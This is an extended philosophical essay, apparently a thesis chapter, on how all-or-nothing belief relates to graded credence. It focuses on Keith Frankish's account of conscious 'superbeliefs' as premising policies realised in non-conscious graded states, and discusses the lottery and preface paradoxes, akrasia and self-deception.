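The most serious objection to Jeffrey comes from decision theory. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) describe Renzo, who has to return a DVD before the shop closes. An express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of missing his stop, which would mean a $5 fine. The expected cost of the second train is 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $7 = $4.50, so he takes the express.

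Renzo's calculation leaves out many possibilities. He could add a 0.0001 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. He would then have four situations to consider instead of two, and the expected costs would become $4.5002 for the cheaper train and $3.0003 for the express. Ten more yes-or-no possibilities would give him 4,096 situations, too many to work through before the shop shuts. Leonard Savage, whose work shaped modern decision theory, accepted that people must treat some uncertain outcomes as if they were certain.

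Wedgwood points out that, on many versions of decision theory, a person calculates expected value from a list of possible situations and must be certain that exactly one of them is the actual one. Someone deciding whether to take the bus from London to Oxford may consider light traffic and heavy traffic but not a crash. He then has to treat "the traffic will be light or heavy, and the bus will arrive" as certain, although his evidence does not make it certain.

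Jeffrey has two replies. His own evidential decision theory does not need a list of this kind, and Wedgwood simply assumes that this theory is false. (Ross and Schroeder think that similar difficulties arise for other versions of decision theory too.) Jeffrey could also say that Renzo adopts an assumption for one calculation and then drops it, whereas beliefs are supposed to last. So the objection shows that people with limited time have to take uncertain things for granted, but a further argument is needed to show that they do so by having beliefs.

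### Belief as certainty in a context

If belief were certainty, the conjunction rule would hold, because two claims that each have probability 1 also have probability 1 together. The usual objection to equating belief with certainty is that people are certain of very little. In Wedgwood's example, somebody can believe both that Dushanbe is the capital of Tajikistan and that 1 + 1 = 2, but be more confident of the arithmetic.

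Roger Clarke answers this objection in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) by making a person's credence in a claim depend partly on which alternatives she takes seriously at the time. If Ana gives no thought to poisonous lookalikes when she labels a photograph of her mushroom, her credence that it is edible is 1. In the kitchen she takes the lookalikes seriously, and her credence is 0.98. She therefore believes the mushroom is edible while labelling the photograph but not while cooking, when the belief could lead her to eat it. The same approach can be applied to the paradoxes. Someone thinking about the lottery takes every ticket seriously as a possible winner, so she does not believe that any particular ticket will lose. The historian is certain of each claim as she writes it, but less than certain when she turns to the preface and thinks about mistakes.

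It is hard to explain what moves a person from one context to another. Under Bayes' rule, evidence cannot lower a credence of 1. If P(H) is 1, P(not-H) is 0, so the term for not-H drops out of the denominator and P(H | E) is 1 whatever E is. Suppose Ana, while labelling the photograph, notices a ring on the stem typical of a poisonous species. Bayes' rule would leave her certain that the mushroom is edible. To start doubting, she must take seriously the possibility that it is poisonous, and the natural explanation is that she had some slight confidence in that possibility all along. If so, her graded confidence that the mushroom was edible never reached certainty.

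Clarke describes his framework as a modified Bayesianism and argues that it keeps the explanatory successes of the original. As Keefe (2026) explains it in *Belief, certainty and vagueness*, Clarke lets a person's credence be 1 in one context and lower in another even though her evidence has not changed. Keefe argues that the position is not viable.

Clarke returned to the question in a debate with Julia Staffel, *Are Credences Different From Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel, 2024). He argues that belief is a special kind of credence, just as a circle is a special kind of ellipse. Staffel replies that we should distinguish mental states from the models that represent them. A model may assign the number 1 to everything Ana takes for granted, even though her mental state may differ from that of somebody who has ruled out every possibility of error.

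### Belief as what one takes for granted

Ross and Schroeder think the need for assumptions like Renzo's helps show what belief is. On their account, believing a claim involves a disposition to treat it as true in reasoning, weighing one's options exactly as one would if one supposed it were true. The disposition works automatically, because checking first whether each assumption was safe would require other assumptions. Other considerations, such as a vivid danger, can override it. Ana can therefore believe that the mushroom is edible and label the photograph "edible", but still leave the mushroom out of the soup.

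Weatherson quotes a similar view from Staffel, that relying on a belief that it will rain means ruling out a dry day, whereas reasoning with a high credence in rain does not. Weatherson's own example is Sully, a baseball fan who knows that the Boston Red Sox won the World Series in 2004. A stranger offers Sully one of two free bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year. Bet B pays $60 if the winner this year is the team that won in 2004. Sully sees that B pays more if the Red Sox win and that neither bet pays otherwise, so he takes B without thinking about probabilities. His anxious friend Mack wonders whether the Red Sox actually won in 2005, decides that 2004 is very likely right, and also takes B. Weatherson used to infer what people believe from the results of their deliberation, and now thinks he should have looked at the inputs to it.

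Since Sully and Mack make the same choice, the example does not yet support Frankish's fourth premise, that categorical belief makes a difference to what people do. They would choose differently if the prize for bet B were smaller. Suppose Mack's credence that the Red Sox won in 2004 is 0.95, and he gives them a 0.2 chance of winning this year and any other team that might have won in 2004 a 0.03 chance. Bet A is worth 0.2 × $50 = $10 to him. Bet B has a probability of 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.1915 of paying out, so it is worth $11.49 with a prize of $60 but only $9.77 with a prize of $51. At $51, Mack should switch to A, while Sully will stay with B.

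A Bayesian can say that Sully is just more confident than Mack, but that would not explain every pair of choices Sully might make. Suppose he would take B even for one extra cent, but would refuse to risk $1,000 to win $1 on the claim that the Red Sox won in 2004. If he agrees with Mack about this year's chances, the first choice requires a credence above 0.9997 in the 2004 win. The second requires a credence below about 0.9991, if each dollar matters equally to him. No single credence explains both choices, but they make sense if he takes the 2004 win for granted when choosing B and not when a mistake would be expensive. An experimenter would still need to rule out other explanations, such as a special dislike of large losses.

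Some evidence suggests that people reason as Sully does. The psychologist Barbara Malt and her colleagues had people read a story in which a character glimpses an animal. Some versions said that it was a dog, and others that the character thought it was probably a dog. Readers of both versions gave much the same probability that the animal chewed slippers. Those who had read "probably" remembered the word but did not use the uncertainty in their estimates.

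Philosophers who accept this general picture disagree about what happens to a belief when the stakes rise. Ross and Schroeder say that Ana keeps her belief in the kitchen but temporarily stops using it in her reasoning. Weatherson thinks that most people lose the belief itself, much as a driver swaps a street directory for a different map to go hiking. He is less confident of this than of most of his other claims.

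Wedgwood starts with a worry about coherence. Suppose someone believes a claim and has a credence of 0.9 in it, and a second claim has a probability of 0.99 if the first is true and cannot be true otherwise. Her credence in the second claim should be 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. But if she takes the first claim for granted, she should give the second a probability of 0.99. She seems to be treating the first claim as both certain and uncertain. Wedgwood resolves this by giving her two sets of credences. Her theoretical credences reflect how well the evidence supports each claim, and she uses her practical credences to make decisions. To believe something categorically is to be stably disposed to have a practical credence of 1 in it for all normal purposes. Wedgwood believes that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and he would still believe it while declining a bet that paid him $1 if he was right and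 led to his death by torture if he was wrong.

All these accounts need to explain what makes a person stop taking a claim for granted. If Ana weighs her credence against the stakes each time, the Bayesian challenge returns, because her credences and desires determine the decision and her belief only puts it into effect. If the danger simply has to come to mind, as Ross and Schroeder suggest, belief does save her effort, but she will eat the mushroom on a day when poisonous lookalikes don't occur to her. That is a problem for a theory of ideal choice, though it is very plausible as a description of people. Frankish instead holds that categorical beliefs work through graded ones.

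People also take things for granted without believing them. A defence lawyer may plan her case on the assumption that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Requiring the disposition to be automatic helps exclude this assumption as a belief, because the lawyer adopts it deliberately and only for her work. This requirement is less helpful to Frankish, who thinks people actively commit themselves to their categorical beliefs.

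### Two kinds of belief

Ross and Schroeder conclude that no combination of credences and preferences could amount to a belief. They imagine Quirin, who takes a claim for granted when his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but treats it as merely very probable when his credence is higher. On the Lockean view, belief is credence above a threshold, so Quirin would still believe the claim as his confidence rose past 0.999999, but he would no longer be disposed to take it for granted. High credence therefore cannot be belief if belief essentially involves this disposition. A Lockean can answer that belief need not essentially involve it, and that high credence produces it in ordinary people, though not in someone as unusual as Quirin.

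Jonathan Weisberg uses psychology to reach a similar conclusion in *Belief In Psyontology*. He treats all-or-nothing belief and credence as equally fundamental. On his view, talk of all-or-nothing belief is not a loose way of describing credences.

Dualists agree with Frankish that categorical belief is more than high credence. Their main difficulty is explaining why categorical belief and credence so rarely conflict. Hardly anyone categorically believes that it will rain while having a credence of 0.3 in rain. The Lockean view already implies this agreement, but dualists have to add a mechanism that produces it. They also need psychological evidence that neither kind of belief depends on the other, not just that both exist.

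Gilbert Harman proposed building credences out of categorical beliefs, rather than the reverse. A credence of 0.63 in rain might be a plain belief that rain has a probability of 0.63. Wedgwood objects that nobody thought of measuring probabilities precisely until the seventeenth century, so on this view Plato and Aristotle had no degrees of confidence. This is a good argument against equating credences with beliefs about numbers, but it is weaker against a version that uses beliefs such as "rain is more likely than snow", which Plato could certainly have had.

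### What an account of categorical belief must explain

One more version of the Lockean thesis would deal with the mushroom. Several philosophers, including Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, have proposed that the threshold for belief moves with the stakes, so that a person believes a claim only if her credence is high enough to justify acting as if it were true. In the kitchen Ana would need a credence above 0.999. At 0.98 she does not believe that the mushroom is edible, and the conflict disappears. Ross and Schroeder test this proposal against four features of ordinary belief, which any other account must explain too:

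- Someone who believes a false claim is wrong about it. Someone who gives the claim a credence of 0.99 can protest that she took no stand and allowed for its being false. This counts against a fixed threshold as much as a moving one.
- A rational person's beliefs do not come and go with changes that have no bearing on whether they are true. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she would not bet her life on it to win a penny. If the threshold moved with the stakes, she would stop believing it as soon as somebody offered her the bet.
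- It is rational to believe a claim only if the evidence clearly favours it. Hardly anything that anyone does depends on whether Salvador Dalí's moustache was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long. Any credence in the claim, however low, would therefore justify acting as if it were true, and people would count as believing it with no evidence at all.
- A few closely related beliefs should be consistent. On the moving threshold, the same people would also count as believing that the moustache was not twice as wide. Ross and Schroeder explain the demand for consistency by economy, since it takes less effort to check a belief for conflicts once, when forming it, than every time one relies on it.

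An account of belief must also explain how people can believe something without being certain of it, reason as if they were certain, and stop reasoning that way when a mistake would do too much harm. Ross and Schroeder attribute the demands for stability, evidence and consistency to the limits of human thinking, and they allow that believers very unlike humans might not be subject to them.

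## How conscious belief could be built out of graded non-conscious states

People often reason from a claim as if they were certain of it when they are not, and they stop doing so when a mistake would be too harmful. Frankish's fifth premise accounts for this by treating categorical belief as a policy. A person either has a policy or lacks one. She can adopt one without being sure that it will be worthwhile, and she can break it when keeping it would do too much harm. Under the same premise, graded, non-conscious states are enough for having and following such a policy.

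### Bets, opinions and premises

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, traces the idea to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who in 1971 compared assenting to a claim with betting on its truth. A gambler's confidence in a horse may rise and fall after she bets on it, but her bet stays the same. In de Sousa's view, someone who assents to a claim likewise forms a flat-out attitude that can exist alongside a changing credence. The comparison also suggests why belief can't be defined as confidence above some threshold, since two people can be equally confident in a horse when only one has bet on it.

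Daniel Dennett developed the idea in 1978 by proposing that people bet on sentences. He observed that anyone who has a language has a great many sentences to sort into true and false, and he called the resulting attitude an opinion. For example, a character reading a newspaper in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* mutters that Balzac was married in Berditchev. Dennett remembered the sentence, and although he had little conviction about it, he would have bet on it in a quiz. He thought this state was radically unlike a perceptual belief, which does not seem to involve sentences. A person can even hold an opinion that she barely understands. Frankish says that he would offer "Quarks have half-integer spin" if asked for a fact about quarks, though he could explain it only very vaguely.

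In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), Frankish objects that Dennett gives opinions no direct part in reasoning or in guiding action. An opinion about Balzac's wedding, for example, may help someone answer a quiz question but does little else. L. J. Cohen's notion of acceptance connects opinions to reasoning and action. In *The premising machine*, Frankish (2004) quotes Cohen's definition, on which to accept a claim is to have or adopt a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" it. A person who follows the policy uses the claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. Frankish takes this to be a commitment to behave in a certain way, and he calls such commitments premising policies.

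Frankish adds to Cohen's notion the claims that some premising policies are the conscious beliefs people ordinarily talk about, and that a person has these policies because she has suitable graded beliefs and desires. He also borrows Dennett's picture of the conscious mind as a virtual machine, which exists because of how something else runs, like a calculator on a phone. Hutto (2007), reviewing the book in *Mind and Supermind, by Keith Frankish*, notes that Dennett's machine produces something like a stream of consciousness, whereas Frankish's works through arguments. Toribio thinks the two proposals are closer than Frankish suggests.

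### From a sentence to an action

Frankish's own example concerns a packet of crackers. Suppose Ana already accepts that she should avoid foods containing monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, and sees it listed on a packet of her favourite crackers. On Frankish's account, the following then happens:

1. Ana considers the sentence "These crackers contain monosodium glutamate", probably in inner speech.
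2. She commits herself to using it as a premise. This need not be a separate act, because telling herself that the crackers contain it can be a way of making up her mind.
3. She forms a basic belief, which is graded and non-conscious, that she has made this commitment.
4. She also has a basic desire to keep to her commitments.
5. The belief and the desire together lead her to reason from the premise. She says to herself, "So I should avoid these crackers", accepts this conclusion as a further premise, and puts the packet back.

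The account must explain how silently saying a sentence can change what a person does. In the conference handout *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction*, Frankish (2013) proposes that inner speech is a way of stimulating oneself. Ana forms a mental image of an utterance, much as she might rehearse a movement before making it. When she attends to the image, her language system interprets it, and its meaning becomes available to her other non-conscious processes, as if another person had spoken to her. A statement may produce a belief, a question may prompt an answer, and an instruction may prompt a decision.

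One image can lead to another, and a person's basic beliefs about which steps of reasoning are justified help determine their order. Ana moves from her two premises to "So I should avoid these crackers" because she non-consciously takes this step to be good and wants to reason well. She doesn't have to state a rule of logic to herself first.

This would explain several familiar features of conscious reasoning. It is slow because each step requires a cycle of non-conscious processing, and it proceeds one step at a time because a person can rehearse only one utterance at a time. It is conscious because it uses sensory images, which become widely available when the person attends to them. People can improve at it, as they can at other skills, for example by being taught which arguments are valid.

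The exact words matter less for Frankish than for Dennett. If Ana thinks "glutamate in those" the next day, she is still following the same policy, so Frankish describes her commitment as a commitment to a proposition, although using the proposition usually requires some words for it. He explains desire in a similar way, with a superdesire being a commitment to treat an outcome as a goal in explicit reasoning. Parents who tell a child to decide what she wants are urging her to form a superdesire.

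### A graded belief about an all-or-nothing commitment

Frankish calls a conscious belief of this kind a superbelief. In his 2024 account, having the superbelief that p is having the basic belief that one has committed oneself to treating p as a premise. The name comes from "supervene". On this account, Ana's superbeliefs supervene on her basic beliefs, which means that her superbeliefs cannot change unless her basic beliefs do.

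The formula also suggests how a categorical belief could depend on graded states. Ana may have a credence of 0.97 that she has made the commitment and a credence of 0.9 that the crackers contain glutamate. If a friend tells her that the recipe may have changed, the second credence might fall to 0.8 while the first stays the same. The premise itself has no number attached. As long as Ana follows her policy, she reasons from "these crackers contain it" just as she would if she were certain.

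This separates superbelief from high credence, as Frankish's third premise requires. It also explains why the lottery ticket and the football score differ. A ticket holder has good reason not to adopt "my ticket will lose" as a premise, because reasoning from it would lead her to throw the ticket away. Someone who reads the score in a newspaper has no similar reason to avoid adopting it as a premise.

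It is less clear how confident Ana must be that she has made a commitment. Hutto observes that Frankish gives no figure, though he thinks we should be able to tell in a particular case when her confidence is too low. Vagueness is less of a problem here than it is for the Lockean thesis, because people usually know what they have made up their minds about, so few cases will be close to the boundary.

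The 2024 formula mentions only a belief, whereas in 2004 Frankish held that graded beliefs and desires together realise a premising policy. The difference matters for someone who remembers settling a question but no longer has any desire to stand by her answer. She still has the superbelief under the 2024 formula, though it has no effect on her, whereas under the 2004 version she has lost it. The 2004 version fits better with Frankish's fourth premise, that categorical belief affects what people do.

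Frankish has also doubted whether to call the commitment a belief. In *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, written after the book, he takes seriously Peter Carruthers's view that only sensory states are conscious. If that is right, what we call a conscious thought is an image of a sentence, and all belief is non-conscious. Ana's silent sentence would then lead to a non-conscious belief about her commitment, and that belief would have much the same effects as a belief about the crackers. By 2024, Frankish again favoured counting premising policies as a form of belief, because people often mean such commitments when they talk about their beliefs. Both works describe the same mechanism, so the disagreement is largely about whether to call its product a belief.

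### Accepting a claim without believing it

Not every premising policy is a belief. In *Superbelief and the supermind*, Frankish (2004) describes a lawyer, Ally, who accepts for professional purposes that her client is innocent but may not believe it. She can go through all the same steps as Ana. She tells herself that he is innocent, commits to reasoning from this, and concludes that somebody else must have had the keys and that she should ask for the telephone records. Her commitment affects what she does, but Frankish calls it "non-doxastic", meaning it is not a belief.

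Frankish thinks people can adopt beliefs deliberately, so he can't rule out Ally's premise as a belief just because she adopted it deliberately. In the 2004 book he relies on two other differences between her premise and a superbelief. A superbelief is a premise for general use, while Ally uses hers only to defend her client and wouldn't rely on his innocence when deciding whether to lend him her car. A superbelief also requires high confidence in the claim itself, which Ally may not have.

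This second requirement is a problem for Ana's "It will rain", because her credence in rain is 0.63, which hardly seems high. If it is not high enough, she does not believe that it will rain and merely accepts it for the purpose of planning her weekend. Frankish's later work on deciding to believe suggests a weaker requirement, that the person have better evidence for a claim than against it. Ana meets this requirement, which is also closer to how people talk, since many would call her remark a statement of belief. But belief then has to be distinguished from acceptance mainly by the fact that acceptance is restricted to particular purposes.

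In *Deciding to Believe Again* (2007), Frankish defends direct activism, the view that people can form beliefs directly, by an act of their own. The usual objection is that people could then believe whatever they liked, yet nobody can come to believe that it will stay dry just because a friend offers her $100 to believe it. Frankish answers by distinguishing two forms of the thesis that people can believe at will. The weak form says that a person can settle a question by deciding what to believe when her evidence already favours one answer, while the strong form says that she could do so just for the $100. He thinks the strong form is false, and not just because of some limitation in human psychology. Acceptance differs from belief in this respect, since Ally, a lawyer, can accept her client's innocence because she is being paid to defend him.

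Requiring high confidence also brings back the preface paradox. The historian can adopt a policy of using each claim in her book as a premise, but following these policies would require her to accept that all the claims are true, which she thinks unlikely. In 2004, Frankish thought we must live with this conflict because our idea of rationality includes requirements that cannot all be met.

### Three layers

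Frankish's account has three layers. The top layer, the supermind, consists of a person's superbeliefs and superdesires and the conscious reasoning that uses them. Below it is the basic mind, which consists of her graded, non-conscious beliefs and desires, including those about her own commitments. The lowest layer is the "sub-mind" of subpersonal mechanisms, and Frankish says that everyday psychology includes no claims about what these mechanisms are like.

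He uses "realisation" for the relation between the upper two. If Ana has the right basic beliefs and desires, and they lead her to reason in the right way, that is enough for her to have a supermind. Her supermind isn't a second thinker who receives reports from the first. He compares explicit reasoning to a war game that a general plays to decide how to position real troops. The moves in the game affect the battlefield because the general acts on them.

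Frankish treats the states of the basic mind as dispositions to behave and does not assume that each has a separate place in the brain. The supermind has more structure. People ordinarily assume that they can gain or lose one belief at a time, and that a particular belief can lead to an action while others play no part. Philosophers call this assumption propositional modularity, and some have feared that neuroscience will refute it by showing that brains do not store information in separate pieces. On Frankish's account, the assumption is true of the supermind whatever the brain is like. Ana can withdraw her commitment about the crackers and keep all her others.

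He admits that treating basic beliefs as mere dispositions makes his task harder, and says this is partly why he does it. If dispositions can realise a structured supermind, basic states with more structure should also be able to. Readers who want a richer basic mind can therefore substitute one without giving up his account of the supermind. Hutto doubts the substitution is so easy, because a basic mind must be able to represent its owner's policies.

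In 2009, Frankish connected this picture with dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, controlled thinking (System 2). He identified System 2 with reasoning at the personal level and System 1 with subpersonal reasoning. The 2013 handout illustrates the difference with singing and pumping blood: a person sings for her own reasons, whereas her heart pumps blood without her doing anything. On this view, System 2 reasoning consists of actions, such as forming the image of a sentence, while System 1 processes are not actions of the person.

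This seems to exclude the basic mind, whose beliefs belong to the person even though she does not reason with them consciously. The two schemes are compatible if the 2009 one classifies processes and the 2004 one classifies states. Ana's confidence that it will rain is a state of Ana, but she did not carry out the process that raised it when the sky darkened. System 2 would then consist of the supermind's processes, and System 1 would include the subpersonal processes that form her basic beliefs and combine them with her desires.

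Frankish's later scheme requires the person to have basic beliefs anyway. In this scheme, an intentional action is one that responds to beliefs and desires, and each step of conscious reasoning is an intentional action. If the beliefs and desires behind each step had come from conscious reasoning, Ana would have to reason consciously about whether to reason consciously, and so on without end. So beliefs and desires that did not come from conscious reasoning must lead her to start.

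In the 2024 essay, Frankish makes the same point by extending Dennett's image of a tower in which each floor houses creatures with better ways of solving problems than those below. Natural selection has fixed the responses of the creatures on the bottom floor. Those on the second learn by trial and error, those on the third predict the results of an action before trying it, and those on the fourth use language and other products of culture. Frankish adds a penthouse for creatures that also make explicit commitments and reason from them. These creatures depend on abilities from the lower floors to choose which premises to accept, which goals to pursue and whether to act on their conclusions.

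According to Strasser's summary of a 2021 paper by Frankish, Frankish presents the two minds as levels of organisation. The newer one, the supermind, is virtual and results from habits that people acquire from their culture, so we should not expect to find it in its own part of the brain. Brain scans that show different activity in fast and slow thinking would neither confirm nor refute this view, because people who talk to themselves will use the speech areas of their brains whichever theory is right.

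### Weakness of will and self-deception

Having a superbelief doesn't guarantee that a person will act on it. Her desire to keep the commitment has to compete with everything else she wants. Some invented numbers for the crackers illustrate how. Suppose that Ana's credence that she is committed to avoiding them is 0.97, that keeping such a commitment is worth 5 units to her, and that eating the crackers would give her 2 units of pleasure. Leave aside any non-conscious worry she may have about glutamate itself. Then:

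expected value of keeping the commitment = 0.97 × 5 = 4.85

Since 4.85 is greater than 2, she puts the packet back. If she is very hungry and the pleasure is worth 6, she eats the crackers, even though she still has the commitment and may be telling herself not to. This is weakness of will, or akrasia. If the pleasure is worth 2, she eats them only if her credence that she made the commitment falls below 0.4, and we would more naturally call that forgetting what she had decided. So on this account, weakness of will usually comes from a strong competing desire.

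Philosophers have found weakness of will puzzling because a person seems to freely do what she judges to be worse. Donald Davidson and David Pears suggested that the mind contains conflicting parts that behave like separate agents. Frankish instead locates the conflict between the two levels of a single mind. When Ana is hungry, she is committed to abstaining but her graded desires favour eating, which can explain why she eats without a second agent.

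Hutto concludes that weak-willed people are not irrational at the basic level. Ana chose the option with the higher expected value given her desires. She broke a commitment, which is a different kind of failure, and she may reasonably reproach herself for it. This account is attractive for a dieter who eats a biscuit, but it may be too lenient when a person's basic desires are themselves foolish, because the calculation shows only that she acted in line with them.

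A commitment can also conflict with a person's basic beliefs. In *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, Frankish describes Jo, who sincerely affirms that black people are no less trustworthy than white people but consistently treats them as less trustworthy. She has to hire one of two highly recommended builders, Peter, who is white, and Paul, who is black. Her basic belief that black people are less trustworthy, combined with her desire for a trustworthy builder, inclines her to hire Peter. She also believes that she is committed to the opposite view and wants to stand by that commitment, which inclines her to toss a coin. She acts on whichever desire is stronger. Frankish identifies willpower with the desire to stand by such commitments.

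He predicts from this that reminding people like Jo of the reasons for their commitment, or of the importance of integrity, should reduce their bias, and that encouraging them to trust their gut feelings should increase it. A confirmed prediction would be evidence that commitments influence behaviour, but people who have just heard about integrity may also behave better to impress the experimenter, whether or not they have made any commitment. A better test would compare people who had made the commitment with people who had not, and measure their behaviour when they thought no one was watching.

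Self-deception works in much the same way, except that the competing desire affects reasoning. According to Hutto's summary, a self-deceived person fails to carry out a premising policy because her non-conscious desire to be shielded from a truth is stronger than her desire to weigh the evidence properly. Suppose Ana's accounts suggest that her friend and business partner is stealing. Following the evidence is worth 4.85 to her, the same as keeping her other commitment, but not having to think of her friend as a thief is worth 7. She therefore never draws the obvious conclusion, and tells herself that the bank must have made a mistake.

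Her basic credence that he is stealing may still be 0.8, and it may show when she changes the password or stops leaving cash in the office. Self-deception is traditionally puzzling because it seems to require the same person to both know the truth and not know it. Ana can do both because her credence in the theft is high, but the theft never enters her conscious reasoning. This requires only a desire strong enough to keep her from following the evidence, not a secret plan to mislead herself.

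### An answer to the Bayesian challenge

According to the Bayesian challenge, a plain belief is either useless or harmful, because a person's credences and desires already determine what she should do. Frankish accepts that they determine what she does, but replies that the plain belief consists of some of them. The challenge covers Ana's credence in rain and her dislike of getting wet, but she also has credences about her own commitments and a desire to keep them. An explanation that cites her plain belief does not compete with one that cites all her graded states, because both describe the same person, at different levels of organisation.

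The case of Sully, the baseball fan, shows that the plain belief can affect choices. He would rather bet that this year's winner will be the team that won in 2004 than bet that the Red Sox will win, if the first bet paid one cent more. But he would refuse to risk $1,000 to win $1 on the Red Sox having won in 2004, and no single credence explains both choices.

Now suppose that Sully is no more confident than his friend Mack, whose credence in the 2004 win is 0.95, but that reasoning from his premise is worth $5 to him:

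- Bet A is worth $10 to both men. Bet B, with a prize of $50.01, is worth about $9.58 to Mack, who takes A. For Sully the commitment adds $5, which makes B worth $14.58, and he takes it.
- Risking $1,000 to win $1 has an expected value of 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $1,000 = −$49.05. The commitment raises this only to −$44.05, so Sully refuses.

Any value for the commitment between about $0.43 and $49 would give the same two choices. Sully and Mack have the same credence in the 2004 win but act differently because only Sully treats the win as settled. Frankish's fourth premise requires this difference to action, and graded states are enough to produce it.

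The same reasoning applies to Ana's mushroom. Eating it had an expected value of −19.02. If she has committed to treating it as edible, and keeping that commitment is worth 4.85, the total is still −14.17, so she leaves it out of the soup and can keep her belief. She doesn't have to calculate anything consciously, because her basic beliefs and desires determine whether she follows her policy.

Sully's commitment makes him choose a bet worth 42 cents less by Mack's reckoning, which raises the question of why anyone should want such commitments. Frankish answers that conscious reasoning can deal with problems that fast, non-conscious processes fail to solve. It is slow but flexible, and a person can examine her arguments, improve them and learn new ways of arguing. She needs premises that stay in place from one step to the next, and having them may be worth losing a few cents now and then.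 This gives creatures with limited basic minds a good reason to make commitments and to care about keeping them, though it would not apply to an ideal Bayesian agent that could solve every problem without explicit reasoning.

If a theorist could change the value placed on a commitment for each decision, she could explain any choice Sully made. She would therefore have to estimate that value from some of his bets and use it to predict others. She would also need evidence that he had made a commitment, such as his having told himself that the Red Sox won in 2004, because a dislike of complicated calculations might lead him to the same choices.

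## Whether the conscious mind is really realised in the graded one

On Frankish's account, Ana's plain beliefs consist of graded states. She is fairly sure that she has committed herself to certain premises, and she wants to keep her commitments. One might draw any of three conclusions from this account, each stronger than the one before:

- Realisation is possible. Graded beliefs and desires, suitably arranged, would be enough to give somebody categorical beliefs.
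- Realisation is how human minds work. When people consciously believe something, their belief consists of such states.
- Realisation is the only way to have categorical beliefs. Nothing could have them without graded states to build them from.

Frankish argues for the first and treats the second as a question for psychologists. There is little reason to accept the third, and his argument does not depend on it. Conscious beliefs could still be categorical if they had their own machinery in the brain, separate from anything graded.

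### What "realised" means

Toribio complains that Frankish never says exactly how to understand realisation, although it plays an important role in his theory. Another reviewer of the book agrees, and adds that Frankish has no theory of how a creature with only a basic mind comes to have a supermind too.

Frankish says that superbeliefs cannot change unless basic beliefs do, but this claim doesn't explain why. Superbeliefs might consist of basic beliefs, or some mechanism might coordinate two separate stores of belief. Someone who thinks the two minds are separate could accept the second explanation.

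A defender can borrow a fuller definition of realisation from functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does. Ana's superbelief that the crackers contain glutamate is available whenever she reasons about what to eat, combines with her other premises, stays in place until she withdraws it, and leads to conclusions that usually affect her behaviour. Her graded states realise the superbelief if they play this role, just as electrical states in a calculator realise addition. This definition is clear enough to support the claim that realisation is possible.

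It also shows that graded beliefs and desires are not enough on their own. Ana needs words for her premise, and she has to hold them in memory and understand her own inner speech. Frankish allows for this in a later handout (2013), which describes conscious thinking as only "partially realized" in cycles of fast processing. The fifth premise therefore needs a small change, to the claim that graded states are enough for a creature that can talk to itself. This change may matter more than it seems to, because Ana either says "these crackers contain it" or does not, and part of the all-or-nothing character of her belief may come from the words.

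Strasser's summary of Frankish's later work mentions habits that people pick up from their culture as a way of acquiring a supermind. Fletcher and Carruthers (2012), in *Metacognition and reasoning*, similarly describe managing one's own reasoning as a "cobbled-together skill", made up of strategies that people learn for themselves or from others and that draw on existing mechanisms. A child might learn to answer other people's questions and then start putting questions to herself, without growing any new part of the brain. This answers the reviewer in outline, though only studies of children could show whether they learn this way.

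### Beliefs about one's own commitments

Ana can believe non-consciously that she has committed herself to a premise only if she can represent herself, a policy, and the claim the policy concerns. Hutto thinks this is too much for the basic mind as Frankish describes it. Frankish gives the supermind the features most characteristic of belief, which leaves the basic mind with dispositions that depend on everything the person believes and wants. Hutto suggests that such a mind may be in one tangled overall state that does not divide into beliefs and desires. We could still describe it as if it had them, but we sometimes describe inanimate things that way too. Introspection cannot settle the matter either, because nobody has special authority about her own basic mind.

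Frankish seems willing to leave the nature of the basic mind open. Hutto argues that he cannot, because if Ana has no real belief about her commitment at the lower level, her superbelief has nothing to consist of.

A defender could reply that a belief about a commitment can itself be a disposition, provided that the disposition is broad enough. If Ana is confident that she has committed herself, she will return to the premise tomorrow, correct herself when she reaches for the packet, and tell a friend that she has made up her mind. She will also stop doing these things if she finds a note in her own handwriting saying that she changed her mind. None of this requires a separate item in her head that stands for the commitment. But the belief then explains rather little. Saying that Ana reasons from the premise because she believes she is committed to it is close to saying that she does so because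 she tends to. The belief still explains something, since the disposition also covers what she would do if she found the note.

A defender could instead accept that the basic mind can have fairly sophisticated thoughts. Carruthers (2017), in *Mindreading in adults*, argues that people use a single set of concepts to work out what others think. These concepts come from a system that runs automatically where it can. When this is not enough, the system works with memory and slower procedures, such as rotating a mental image to work out what someone else can see. If Carruthers is right, fast processes already have concepts for thinking about thoughts. Ana would then need no second set for a non-conscious belief about her own commitments, although that belief concerns her own mind and his article is about understanding other people's.

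The second reply is better, and it is compatible with Frankish's argument, which requires only that beliefs at the upper level be conscious and categorical. Propositional thought also occurs at the lower level, since even a credence in rain is a credence in a proposition. But the reply leaves him with a narrower claim about what is possible. A creature whose credences concerned only food and predators could not have superbeliefs, however well those credences followed Bayes' rule.

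### Confidence and the preface

Requiring high confidence for a superbelief brings back the preface paradox, because the historian is confident of each claim in her book but not of all of them together. Frankish thought in 2004 that we must live with this conflict. The reviewer who asked how superminds arise wonders why we should not then keep only graded belief.

His later work requires only that the evidence favour the claim. This weaker requirement postpones the problem but does not solve it. The historian has a credence of 0.99 in each claim. If high confidence means at least 0.95, she can combine five claims before her credence in the combination falls too low. If that credence only has to be above 0.5, she can combine 68.

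A defender can do better by treating the paradox as a conflict between policies. The historian has a policy of reasoning from each of her claims, and perhaps another of accepting nothing she thinks improbable. She can follow both in a short argument, but an argument that uses the whole book forces her to break one, like someone who has promised to attend two parties on the same evening. This explains why she feels drawn both to "everything in my book is true" and to "my book contains a mistake", whereas credences alone would explain only the second attraction.

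The paradox is a problem about how people ought to reason. It does not count against any of the three conclusions, because graded states could realise an inconsistent set of commitments as easily as a consistent one. But it does cast doubt on whether superbelief is a good model of rational belief.

### Whether conscious thoughts are ever decisions or judgements

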